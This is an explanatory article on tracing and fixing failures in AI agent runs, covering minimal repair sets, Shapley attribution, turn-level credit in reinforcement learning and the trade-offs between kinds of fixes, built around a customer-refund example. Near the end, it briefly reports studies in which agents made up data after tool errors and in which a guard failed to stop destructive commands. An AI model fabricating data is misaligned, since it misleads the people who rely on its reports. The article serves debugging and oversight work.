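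The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Sharma tested a method that, like several published replay tools, can change only the agent's own steps. It attributed to the agent all $114,383.40 of the losses that lost or late messages had caused. In one episode, its proposed fix was for the agent to ship the goods at the first step, when the agent had no evidence that the money had arrived. Such a method can't identify a lost message as the cause. Sharma acknowledges that no experiment was needed to show this, but the sum shows how expensive the omission can be. A reviewer who considers only lines of the prompt would also miss a lost message.

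### Failures with no decisive step

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction alone rescues the run. The birthday present example has no such step, assuming that an agent with the right address would still book the slow delivery. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the other in place, so the method finds no decisive step even though anyone reading the conversation can see both mistakes.

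A language model acting as judge will probably name a decisive step even when there isn't one. Xia and colleagues, for example, instruct their judge to choose a single agent even if none has made an obvious mistake. A confident answer from such a judge is therefore not evidence that a decisive step exists.

It is hard to say how often K is empty, because failing to find a correction doesn't prove that none exists. In the CausalFlow experiments, changing one step fixed 42.7% of failed runs. The rate was 52.4% for school arithmetic and 21.9% for hard web questions. The remaining runs may have needed changes to several steps at once, better suggestions than the three the method tried for each step, or information the agent could not find. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that many failures are localized, and in most of the runs they repaired, only one or two steps made a difference when changed.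 This is plausible for arithmetic, where one wrong multiplication makes the answer wrong. It is less convincing for the web questions, because the model that proposed repairs could see the correct answer. When the researchers withheld it, the repair rate for those questions fell by 21 percentage points.

Other researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single responsible step. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that naming one step or agent can miss the joint effect of several small errors, and recommend looking for sets of responsible steps. The method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) is likewise designed to predict a set, on the grounds that experiments on single steps cannot capture compound errors.

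### Minimal repair sets

A minimal repair set is a group of changes that restores success together, while no smaller part of the group does. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, define it by replay. Let S be a group of possible repairs, and let p̂(S) be the share of replays that succeed with all of them in place. Given a threshold θ, such as 80%, S is a minimal repair set if

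p̂(S) ≥ θ, and p̂(T) < θ for every smaller part T of S

The smaller parts include the empty group, so the run must still fail when we change nothing. This definition needs a threshold because a language model's replies vary, whereas Halpern's equations always give one definite outcome. Philosophers have recently extended their definitions to uncertain systems, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

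A failure can have several minimal repair sets. The birthday present failure has one, { address, delivery }, so both need fixing. The cancelled order failure has two, { order number } and { read-back }, so fixing either is enough. A ranked list of suspected causes would show two items in each case, and the team could not tell from it whether to fix both.

The reviewer also has to specify what each repair consists of. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that choosing which components to keep or remove does not fully define what is being measured. In the refund case, repairing the agent's statement could mean deleting it, changing nine days to four, or making the agent open the order, and these repairs might have different success rates.

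### Graph-Constrained Joint Replay

Li and colleagues developed a method, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, to find all the minimal repair sets of one or two changes without trying every pair. It starts from a graph of the run, with an arrow from each message to the messages that depended on it, and proceeds in three stages:

1. It discards every message that has no path to the failure, since repairing such a message can't help.
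2. It lists the remaining messages as single candidates. It adds a pair only if the two messages came from different agents, neither influenced the other, and their effects meet at some later point.
3. It replays the run unchanged to confirm the failure, then tests each single repair and keeps those that work. It skips any pair containing a successful single repair, because that pair can't be minimal, and tests the others.

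For ten messages, trying everything means one unchanged run, ten single repairs and 45 pairs, or 56 tests before any repeats.

The main experiment used constructed workflows in which one agent passes work to two others and a fourth combines their results. The agents did whole-number arithmetic and were simulated without a language model. The planted faults needed a single repair in 30 cases, a joint repair in another 30, and either of two alternative repairs in a further 30. The method found exactly the right sets of repairs in all 90 cases, using an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying everything. Replaying with one repair at a time found none of the 30 joint repairs.

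A pilot with a real language model had 24 cases, eight of each kind. Two agents solved arithmetic problems and sent their results to a fourth agent, and the researchers altered one or both of the numbers on the way. The method again found the right sets in every case, with an average of 10 model calls instead of 21. Testing one repair at a time found none of the eight joint causes, and neither did a language model that only read the log.

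The test conditions were very favourable. The researchers planted all the faults and supplied the correct message for every repair, so the method never had to work out what an agent should have written. The pilot model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is tiny by current standards, and each pilot case had only three messages to consider. A method that tests only single repairs could not find joint ones, so the zeros don't show how common joint repairs are in practice.

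The results also depend on a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the links from the method, the share of cases with exactly the right answer fell from 1.000 to 0.552, averaged over the three kinds. A missing link can make a harmful message look unconnected to the failure, and the method then discards the message without testing it.

A bigger obstacle in a support conversation is that one agent writes all the replies and each reply becomes input to the next, so no two replies meet the conditions for a pair. In 30 further cases, built so that one faulty message influenced the other, the method returned no answer. The shop can still use the definition of a minimal repair set, but it has to choose the combinations itself.

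### The refund case with several repairs

The shop has three possible repairs: adding the line to the prompt, removing the withdrawn policy from the search result, and correcting the agent's statement about nine days. That makes eight combinations, including no repair. The shop has already tested four, and now runs 200 replays of each of the other four from the same point in turn 4.

| Repaired | Success rate |
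|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 5% |
| Prompt line | 25% |
| Policy | 45% |
| Statement | 15% |
| Prompt line and policy | 50% |
| Prompt line and statement | 35% |
| Policy and statement | 90% |
| All three | 95% |

With a threshold of 80%, the only minimal repair set is the policy and the statement. No single repair or other pair comes close to the threshold. Repairing all three also passes it, but that set is not minimal because repairing the prompt line is unnecessary.

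Correcting the statement was the weakest repair when each was tested alone, so a shop that combined its two best single repairs would have chosen a different pair, the prompt line and the policy. Half of its customers would still have received the wrong amount.

An agent needs both the right policy and the right delay to calculate $20. The prompt line overlaps with the policy repair because either can get the agent to use the current policy, so the line adds little once the old policy is gone.

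Which repair sets are minimal also depends on the success threshold. At 40%, removing the policy would be enough by itself, and at 95% the shop would need all three repairs. The shop should therefore decide what success rate it needs before it looks at the results.

### Dividing the gain with Shapley values

The three repairs together raise the success rate from 5% to 95%. To divide those 90 points among them, the shop can use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine making the repairs one after another and noting how much each adds when its turn comes. A repair's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

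φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(repairs before i, and i) − v(repairs before i) ]

Here n is the number of repairs, v is the success rate and the sum runs over all n! orders. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the idea to groups of language-model agents, lists its attractive properties: contributors who play equal parts get equal shares, irrelevant ones get nothing, and the shares sum to the total.

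Three repairs have six orders:

| Order of repair | Prompt line adds | Policy adds | Statement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line, policy, statement | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Prompt line, statement, policy | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Policy, prompt line, statement | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Policy, statement, prompt line | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Statement, prompt line, policy | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Statement, policy, prompt line | 5 | 75 | 10 |
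| Average | 12.5 | 50 | 27.5 |

The averages sum to 90. With 200 replays per combination, each is uncertain by about 4 points either way.

Adding the missing prompt line gains 20 points by itself but only 5 after the other two repairs, and 200 replays are slightly too few to distinguish those 5 points from zero. The reviewer who said the missing line mattered was therefore right about the shop as it was on the day of the refund, but the same statement would be nearly false if the shop had already cleaned up its search index and made the agent check the order. How much a cause matters depends on what else has been fixed, so a report that gives one number for a cause should also list the other repairs in place.

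Causal Agent Replay, the tool that redoes an agent's decisions, also uses Shapley values, because testing one step at a time gives contradictory results when a failure requires two bad steps. Shah explains that if the other step stays bad while one is tested, each step seems fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the true total. If the agent also redoes the other decision, and usually gets it right, each step seems irrelevant. The Shapley value averages over both situations. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps and one harmless one, the tool gave them values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The sum was 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91.

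An even split doesn't show whether both repairs are needed or either would be enough. Each repair gets half of the gain in both cases, but in the first the team has to make both repairs, while in the second it can choose the cheaper one. In one of Sharma's episodes, the merchant lost $28.00 and the method assigned $14.00 to each of two faulty messages. Repairing either message would have saved the whole $28.00, but an operator might reasonably expect to save only $14.00 by repairing one.

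Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they chose the two messages with the highest Shapley values as the repair. This method worked in every case that required repairing both messages, but it also returned both when repairing either one would have been enough.

Minimal repair sets also omit useful information. The set for the refund case doesn't show that the prompt line has any value, or that removing the policy alone would help 40 more customers in every hundred. The shop would want to know both if it couldn't correct the statement. The full table of eight success rates contains everything that either method shows, so a report should include it whenever the shop has the resources to produce it.

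### The cost of testing combinations

Each additional repair doubles the number of combinations to test. Three repairs have eight combinations, so estimating a success rate for each from 200 replays takes 1,600 replays. The refund had five contributing factors, including the customer's own figure and the refund tool's lack of a limit. Testing every combination would take 6,400 replays for five factors and 204,800 for ten.

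Exact Shapley values need all of these combinations. In experiments by Li and colleagues, computing them took an average of 3,285 replays per case, compared with 25 for the team's own method. Sharma reports 280 replays per episode for Shapley values and 2.3 for finding one minimal repair set. Randomly sampling the orders takes fewer replays, and Shah's tool does this within a fixed budget, but fewer samples make the values less certain.

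Testing pairs only among repairs that helped individually saves money, but it would miss the pair in the birthday present case, where neither repair achieves anything alone. In the refund case, a shop that dropped the weakest single repair would have dropped the statement, which the only successful pair needs.

A safer shortcut is to start with everything repaired and remove the repairs one at a time. Programmers use a similar technique, delta debugging, to shrink an input that crashes a program. The shop would first check that all three repairs together work, and the success rate is 95%. Without the prompt line the rate is still 90%, so the line can be left out. Removing the policy repair as well lowers the rate to 15%. Putting it back and removing the statement repair instead gives 45%, so both of those repairs are needed. The shop needs only four success rates to find the minimal repair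 set, and would need only eleven for ten possible repairs. If the run still failed with everything repaired, the shop would know something was missing from its list.

The shortcut assumes that an extra repair never makes things worse, which is usually reasonable but not always true. One of Sharma's agents, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, lost less money overall when messages were faulty, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from acting too soon. The shortcut also finds only one minimal repair set. For the cancelled order, it would find either the order number or the read-back, depending on which the reviewer removed first, and the reviewer would not learn that the other works too.

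## Dividing the outcome among the turns

Shapley values divide the gain in the refund case among the repairs. A reviewer may also want to divide the failure among the agent's replies, to see how much harm each one did. Researchers who train agents face the same task, because they often learn whether a run succeeded only when it ends, and the run may contain dozens of turns. They call this the credit assignment problem. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng et al., 2026) quotes Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

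Dividing a conversation's outcome among its turns is a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 56 methods for assigning credit in language models, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

### Value and turn credit

The value of a point in a conversation is the chance that the conversation will succeed from there if the agent carries on as it usually does. Turn credit is the change in value across one turn:

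credit of turn t = V(after turn t) − V(before turn t)

A reply's credit is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. The value at the end of the run is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the credits add up to the outcome minus the starting value.

The shop can measure values with placebo replays from several points in the refund conversation. With 200 replays from each point, it might get these results:

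| Point in the conversation | Chance of success | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's first reply | 30% | – |
| After the agent confirms nine days (turn 2) | 20% | −10 |
| After the search returns the withdrawn policy (turn 4) | 5% | −15 |
| After the agent promises $200 (turn 6) | 2% | −3 |
| After the payment (turn 8) | 0% | −2 |

The 5% is the placebo rate from the earlier replays, which began in the middle of turn 4. The −3 therefore also covers the agent's statement, later in turn 4, that the old policy applied. The table assumes that the customer's later messages made no difference, since most people would ask how much they were getting and then accept it. With 200 replays per point, the credit of −10 could be anything from about −18 to −2, and the −3 could be zero.

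The most important number in the table is the agent's 30% chance of handling this request correctly before it wrote its first turn. The credits show how that chance fell to zero, but they don't explain why it started so low. If this conversation had gone differently, the agent would usually have made some other mistake and still paid the wrong amount.

The missing prompt line, the refund tool's lack of a limit and the old policy in the search index get no credit, because none of them is a turn. All three were there throughout, so they can lower the value at every point without causing a drop at any turn. To find out how much such a condition matters, the shop has to change it and measure the values again. A reviewer who looked only at the credits would blame turn 4 and conclude that the agent had searched badly.

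Turn 8, where a limit would have taken effect, gets only −2 because the agent was almost certain to fail by then.

### Habits and luck

Turn credit compares a reply with what the agent usually does at that point, which may be very different from what it should do. Suppose the agent opens the order before its first reply in one conversation out of five, and then succeeds 70% of the time. When it doesn't open the order, it succeeds 20% of the time. The value at the start is then

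0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

Confirming the nine days puts the agent 10 points below its average, but opening the order instead would have gained 50. If the agent never opened orders, the value at the start would be 20% and turn 2 would have a credit of zero, even though the mistake would be just as harmful and more common. That makes sense in training, which reinforces whichever of the agent's own attempts went better. For a reviewer it is a serious flaw, because a mistake that the agent makes every time is usually the one most worth fixing.

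A drop in value can also come from something other than the agent. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets. Only one wins, but neither made a better choice than the other. They show that an outcome has three parts:

outcome = value at the start + effects of the agent's actions + effects of the surroundings

Researchers call the effect of an agent's action the action's advantage. In a support conversation, the agent's surroundings include the customer's messages and the results of tool calls. The effect of a search result is the value after that result minus the average value over all the results the search could have returned.

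This makes it possible to split the −15 for turn 4. In the earlier replays, the agent succeeded 5% of the time with the withdrawn policy and 45% of the time with the current one. Suppose the two policy documents are similar enough that either can rank first in the search results, and the agent's search words bring up the withdrawn one four times out of five. Once the agent has chosen those words, its average success rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45% = 13%. The choice of words therefore lowered the success rate by 7 points (from 20% to 13%), and bad luck in which document came up lowered it by the other 8 (from 13% to 5%).

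If the index always returned the withdrawn policy for those words, all 15 points would go to the agent's wording and none to luck. In both cases, whoever left the withdrawn policy in the index gets no share.

The shop could also start measuring before the customer's opening message. If the agent pays the right amount for 80% of all late deliveries, that message lowered the chance of success by 50 points, far more than anything the agent did afterwards.

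### The same credit for every turn

Replaying every point of every run hundreds of times would be far too expensive for training. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, avoids the cost by giving every turn in a run the same credit. The agent attempts the same task G times, and the credit of each run is its result minus the average of the group:

credit of run i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

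Suppose the agent attempts the refund eight times and succeeds twice, with a success scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives every turn of a successful run +0.75 and every turn of a failed run −0.25. (Some versions then divide by the standard deviation of the results.) In one of the successful runs, the agent may have confirmed the nine days before opening the order, and that careless confirmation still gets +0.75. In the failed runs, a sensible question about what the customer wants gets the same −0.25 as the overpayment.

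This partly evens out over many runs, because careless replies are more common in failed runs. But it takes more runs when conversations are longer. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no result, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn.

GRPO also provides no training signal for a task when every attempt at it fails, because every result equals the average. In the first round of training by Fan and colleagues, a small model failed all eight attempts at 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

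### Giving each turn its own credit

The shop's method of sampling continuations from several points is the most direct alternative. VinePPO, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, does this for mathematics. It stops at points within a solution, has the model finish several times from each one, and uses the share of correct answers as that point's value. Sampling this way is harder for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can't go back and try again once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

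A learned critic is a second model that predicts the value at each point, which removes the need for replays. The critic in *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a prediction for each turn and for each token, or piece of a word, within the reply. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, agents trained with GRPO solved 28.7% of the puzzles when the only reward was for finishing. A critic that worked only on whole turns raised this to 78.1%, and VETTA reached 84.9%. On two other tasks, a critic with only two of the original model's 28 layers produced better agents than one with all 28.

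A critic with only the agent's information may not identify a good question until much later in the conversation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the critic information that the agent lacks. In one of its tasks, the agent writes a short computer program for a simulated colleague, who leaves out many of the requirements at first and answers questions for up to ten rounds. The critic has the finished reference program, so it can identify whether a question about a particular requirement was worth asking. The method raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. In the refund case, a critic with the order record could mark turn 2 as harmful before the agent had searched for any policy.

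GiGPO, another 2025 method, compares runs that pass through the same state. If two attempts reach the same search result and only one then opens the order, their outcomes are evidence about which action was better. This needs no critic or extra runs, but it works only if states recur. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* that strict matching leaves some states with nothing to compare, while loose matching treats quite different states as equivalent. Their method gives more weight to states with more similar text. Customers seldom phrase anything the same way twice, so this matching problem would probably be common in support conversations.

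A language model can also judge each turn directly. Fan and colleagues show a general-purpose model the log of a run and ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task. The answer is a probability, which they compare with the probabilities for other steps in attempts at the same task.

On the shopping tasks, the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones. Training on those scores would have taught the agent to search more and buy less, so Fan and colleagues compared purchases only with other purchases.

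In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent names the important turns when it summarises its work so far. The training procedure checks these choices against other attempts at the same question. A turn named only in failed attempts, and in at least two of them, gets a larger penalty. A turn named in both successful and failed attempts gets no bonus. On a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 47.0% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for GRPO. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy was 34.9%.

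### How much turn-level credit helps

Three of these papers report results for the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and then on WebShop:

| Paper | GRPO | GiGPO | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 70.3%, 52.2% | 85.2%, 62.3% | 90.6%, 67.1% |
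| Chen and colleagues | 72.8%, 56.8% | 86.1%, 67.4% | 91.9%, 73.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | 66.3%, 59.1% | 86.3%, 66.1% | 90.0%, 72.2% |

The GRPO scores differ by several points between papers, so comparisons are safest within a row. Every turn-level method still beats GRPO by 7 to 24 points.

The advantage is less reliable elsewhere. When Yin and colleagues trained a model for research questions and tested it on the GAIA benchmark, GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO 34.3%. In Sokoban, GiGPO did much better than GRPO when the agent was rewarded only for finishing, but worse when the agent also received rewards along the way.

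### What the trained agents do better

Training can raise an agent's success rate without improving its decisions at every turn, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained a small model with GRPO and compared it with the untrained version at the same points in a programming task and a grid game. Each version proposed 16 next actions at every point. The researchers scored the programs with tests and calculated the exact value of each move in the game. The trained version's actions were better on average at only 46.8% of the points in the programming task and 42.8% of those in the game.

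Training had mostly taught the agent to recover from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the point they tested, the result reversed, and the trained version did better at 67.3% of the programming points and 65.7% of the game points. After such errors, it succeeded in 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

Recovering takes extra turns. With all ten turns, the trained version solved 59.0% of the programming tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the untrained version. With a quarter of the turns, the trained version did worse, solving 29.2% compared with 34.0%.

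Turn-level credit only partly fixed this. In the grid game, where the researchers could calculate exact values, it helped a lot when turns were scarce. On a tool-use benchmark without exact values, GiGPO and a learned critic did about as well as GRPO. Varying the number of turns allowed during training was simpler and worked better, with an average gain of 7.5 points when agents had only a quarter of the usual turns.

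Zhu and colleagues warn that this pattern is risky for actions that can't be undone, such as financial operations. A support agent that recovers well may confirm a wrong delay and correct itself two turns later, but that ability is of little use once it has paid out money.

### Progress advantage

Most deployers don't train their own agents, but they may be able to use a signal that training leaves behind. Oh and colleagues compare how likely a model is to produce a given step after reinforcement learning with how likely it was before:

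progress advantage = β × log [ P(step after training) / P(step before training) ]

Here β is a constant from the training method. The score is positive if training made the step more likely and negative if less likely. Oh and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly trained model, the score equals the step's advantage. Computing the score requires no human labels or further training.

The score was tested on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, by naming the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error. This method came close to the accuracy of AgenTracer, which was trained specifically for the task, and rivalled it on the hand-built runs. That is impressive for a score not designed for diagnosis, although the task remains hard for every method compared.

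Even if the scores were perfect, choosing the turn with the lowest credit would sometimes identify the wrong step. In the refund case, turn 4 has the lowest credit, but the decisive step under the benchmark's definition is turn 2.

Oh and colleagues also used the score to predict which customer-service conversations had succeeded. They measured the chance that a successful conversation gets a higher score than a failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. For four different agents, the results were between 0.72 and 0.87 on airline conversations and between 0.66 and 0.72 on shop conversations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the transcripts instead, it reached at least 0.85 on the shop conversations of three of the four agents. A strong judge is probably the better choice for this purpose if a team can pay for one.

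The score also requires access to the model from before and after training, which vendors of closed models don't offer. An open model can score another agent's conversations instead. In two tests on airline conversations, this gave 0.75 and 0.73. But the score depends on having the true earlier version of the model. In a test on Sokoban, the researchers used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. They picked a successful attempt every time with the true earlier version, but did only 4.1 points better than picking at random with an approximate substitute.

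### Using turn credit to review one run

Training can tolerate many errors in assigning credit to turns. Fan and colleagues trained for 150 rounds, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per round, for a total of 19,200 runs. A mistake about one turn in one run hardly matters if the credit is right on average. But a reviewer has only one run to explain, so a mistake about turn 4 may lead the team to examine the wrong part of the system.

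The results from Yin and colleagues show that credit can be rough and still be useful. They compared the turns their 32-billion-parameter agent cited with the turns a stronger model identified as important. Agreement was 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, while citing every turn would have scored 60. That was good enough to train the best agent in their comparison, but it would be a weak basis for telling a manager which reply lost the shop $180.

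Some methods also use information that would bias a reviewer. In Fan and colleagues' method, the judge's input includes whether the run succeeded. This does little harm in training, since the outcome is part of the reward anyway, but in a review it brings back the hindsight problem that human readers have.

Credits that come from logs alone have a more basic weakness. Zhang proves that without replays or strong assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent apologises to every angry customer and to no calm ones, the log doesn't record anyone's mood, and every conversation ends well. Perhaps the angry customers would have left if the agent hadn't apologised, or perhaps they didn't need an apology and the calm customers would have been annoyed by one. If half the customers are angry, apologising to everyone rather than to no one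 helps half of them in the first case and harms half of them in the second, but the logs are identical. Zhang therefore treats the scores of critics and judges as predictions until someone has checked them against replays or similar evidence.

Turn credit also depends on what the agent would do next. In the grid game that Zhu and colleagues studied, the trained version succeeded from 51.3% of the error points and the untrained version from 38.6%, so the harm an error does depends on which version makes it. Changing the tools can also change a turn's credit. If the shop added a $50 limit, the refund tool would reject the $200 payment, and the agent might then look up the right amount. The same promise in turn 6 would no longer be nearly fatal. Turn credits are therefore meaningful only for a particular model with a particular prompt and set of tools.

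Measuring values by replay still has advantages over looking for a decisive step. Nobody has to decide what the correct reply would have been, and the result doesn't depend on the judgment of a reader who already knows the ending. For the refund, the shop needs 600 new replays, because it has already measured the 5% and knows the chance after payment is zero.

The value at the start also helps the reviewer decide where to look. If the value starts high and falls sharply at one reply, the reviewer should examine that reply closely, although Fang and colleagues caution that a failure at a task the agent completes 75% of the time may be chance. If it starts low, as in the refund case, the reviewer should look mainly at what was already in place when the customer wrote, such as the prompt, the policy archive and the tools.

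## Choosing a fix and checking that it works

In the replays, 90% of refunds were correct after the shop removed the withdrawn policy from the search result and changed "nine days" to four in the agent's earlier reply at turn 2. The shop can delete the policy permanently, but it can't edit the agent's replies by hand in live conversations, so it also needs a lasting change that gives the agent the true delay. That might be a prompt line telling the agent to open the order first, or code that adds the order record to the model's input as soon as a customer mentions a late delivery, though neither was tested in the replays.

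*DAAF* (2026) likewise argues, about agents in general, that knowing where a failure happened is not enough to determine which lasting part of the system to change. A lasting change also applies to other customers' conversations, where it can help, have no effect or cause new failures.

### Eight kinds of fix

Some fixes depend on the model more than others. A prompt line works only if the model follows it, but a limit in the refund tool's code applies whatever the model writes. The hospital scale of weak and strong actions is based on a similar idea. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) separates changes to an agent's instructions, to the information it receives, and to its working environment, such as tools, permissions and human review.

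The table runs roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. Retraining is the exception, and comes last because it usually costs the most.

| Fix | Causes it can reach | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt line | A missing, wrong or ambiguous instruction | Minutes of writing | The model ignores it, can't carry it out, or applies it in the wrong place |
| Worked examples in the prompt | An instruction that the model misreads | Longer input, and upkeep when policies change | The model copies details that belong only to the example |
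| Change to the history the model receives | Missing, buried or misleading earlier messages | Programming and long test conversations | The code drops something the model needs later |
| Corrected documents | Stale or contradictory information | Someone has to keep looking for errors | Other documents go stale |
| Check by another component | Errors that the checker can recognise in time | Delay and running costs | Missed errors and false alarms |
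| Hard limit in a tool | Any mistake that ends in the forbidden action | Programming, and a route for exceptions | Gaps in the rule, and no effect on what the agent says |
| Handover to a person | Cases that need judgement or authority | Staff time and waiting | People approve without looking |
| Retraining | Habits that persist whatever the prompt | Data and computing, again for each new model | The improvement stays limited to cases like the training examples |

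None of the studies discussed below tested worked examples on their own, so their place in the table is a guess.

Changing the conversation history an agent receives can fix what looks like a bad habit in the model. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), three models asked the user a sensible question, received the answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of episodes. The scaffolding had left the agent's own question out of its next input. When the researchers put it back, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they tested with this change. Retraining would have been a poor fix because it might have taught the models never to ask twice, even when they should. But a later change to one model's weights brought the repeated questions back even with the repaired scaffolding, so developers cannot choose a fix from the symptom alone.

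In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model diagnose failures of this type and rewrite the code that controls what enters the input, what stays and what gets summarised. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one round of changes raised scores on three sets of long tasks by 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, two scores rose by about a point and the third fell by 1.8. These mixed results fit those of the replay experiments that blanked out earlier replies.

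Before anyone can correct a document, someone has to find the errors in it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records 118 failures over about six weeks of daily work with AI agents on one collection of personal documents and scripts. Stale documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures, although 35 of those were found on a single audit day. In a test with 47 known stale statements, one audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12. At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct, so an audit produces little wasted work. The models were good at spotting statements that contradicted another current file, but poor at spotting those that could be identified only from the change history. The shop's withdrawn policy contradicts the current one in the same index, so an audit would have had a decent chance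 of finding it.

Limits in code have gaps too. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a guard that blocks destructive commands. It blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a dangerous command when an extra option came before the text it checked for. An agent may also respond badly when a tool rejects a call. *SCOPE* (2025) reports over 70 cases in which agents misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid uses. Some agents repeated the failed action, and in severe cases agents made up data.

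Handing a case to a person helps only if the person pays attention. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of an agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but someone who nearly always clicks yes could easily approve a $200 refund too.

Retraining is expensive, and it does not guarantee a fix that extends beyond the training cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that gains from training on cases similar to the test did not carry over to separate audits. A shop that retrained its agent on transcripts of coffee-machine refunds would still have to check whether the agent had learned anything about other policies.

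### What a refund limit would do

Suppose the shop caps refunds at $50 per order unless staff approve more. The customer with the late coffee machine is due $20, so the largest possible overpayment falls from $180 to $30, whatever the mistake. The cap has to apply to the whole order, not to each tool call, or the agent could refund $50 four times.

The next table uses the success rates from the earlier replays to give a rough estimate of the average overpayment per conversation, starting from the point where the search has returned the withdrawn policy. It assumes that every failed conversation results in a payment of $200 without the cap and $50 with it.

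| Other changes | Failure rate | No cap | $50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | $171.00 | $28.50 |
| Prompt line | 75% | $135.00 | $22.50 |
| Policy and statement repaired | 10% | $18.00 | $3.00 |

The cap by itself saves far more money than the prompt line, but it doesn't correct the agent's mistaken assumptions. The customer still gets the wrong amount in 95% of these conversations. The agent can also still promise $200 in turn 6 and then have to take it back, or it may tell the customer that the money is on its way. A reviewer who looked only at the size of losses would miss these problems for the customer and call the cap a success.

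To prevent the false promise, the shop has to act earlier. If it uses code to calculate the refund, as Leveson's approach suggested, a separate component could also hold back any reply with a different amount. This would cover turn 6 as well as turn 8, but it would cost more than a cap.

### Prompt edits that break other answers

Rong He's experiment in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) closely resembles what the refund reviewer did. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions using three lines of instructions. The model then received one question it had got wrong and the right answer, and wrote a diagnosis and revised instructions.

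Of 27 usable revisions, 14 corrected the answer to the question that had prompted them, so someone who tested only that question would have judged about half of the revisions successful. Across all 180 questions, however, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on average, and only four revisions improved it. A typical revision corrected about 10 wrong answers and broke about 44 right ones.

Much of the damage came from changes to the answers' format and length, not from worse reasoning. The original instructions included a line that kept answers short and in a fixed format, and most revisions rewrote it. Those revisions lost 26 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the ones that kept the line. Scoring more leniently and allowing longer answers cut the overall loss to about 10 points. In a second study, the model could not edit the format instructions, and the average change on new questions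 was between −1.0 and −0.2 points. The refund reviewer added a line without changing the others, so this kind of loss may be less likely there.

Even a one-line fix can do a lot of harm. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an automated editor that told an agent to write its best estimate when unsure of a value. Some cells in the benchmark were supposed to stay empty, and the agent had been leaving them empty. After the edit, it filled them with guesses, and its score dropped from 0.80 to 0.58. The guesses accounted for 12 of the 13 new task failures. The instruction would have sounded sensible to most readers, but the editor had written it without a fresh analysis of the agent's runs.

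The balance between repairs and new failures is simple arithmetic:

net change = (r × F − b × S) / N

Here F is the number of conversations that failed before the edit, S the number that succeeded, and N the total. The edit repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the successes. Suppose the shop's agent handles 950 of 1,000 conversations correctly, and a new line repairs a fifth of the 50 failures, or 10 conversations. If the line also breaks more than 10 of the 950 successes, about 1.1%, the agent fails more often than before. The better an agent already is, the smaller the share of successes an edit can break before it does more harm than good.

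He also planted wrong rules in the instructions, so that many failures shared a cause the editor could remove. Under these conditions, the 28 revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of them improved it.

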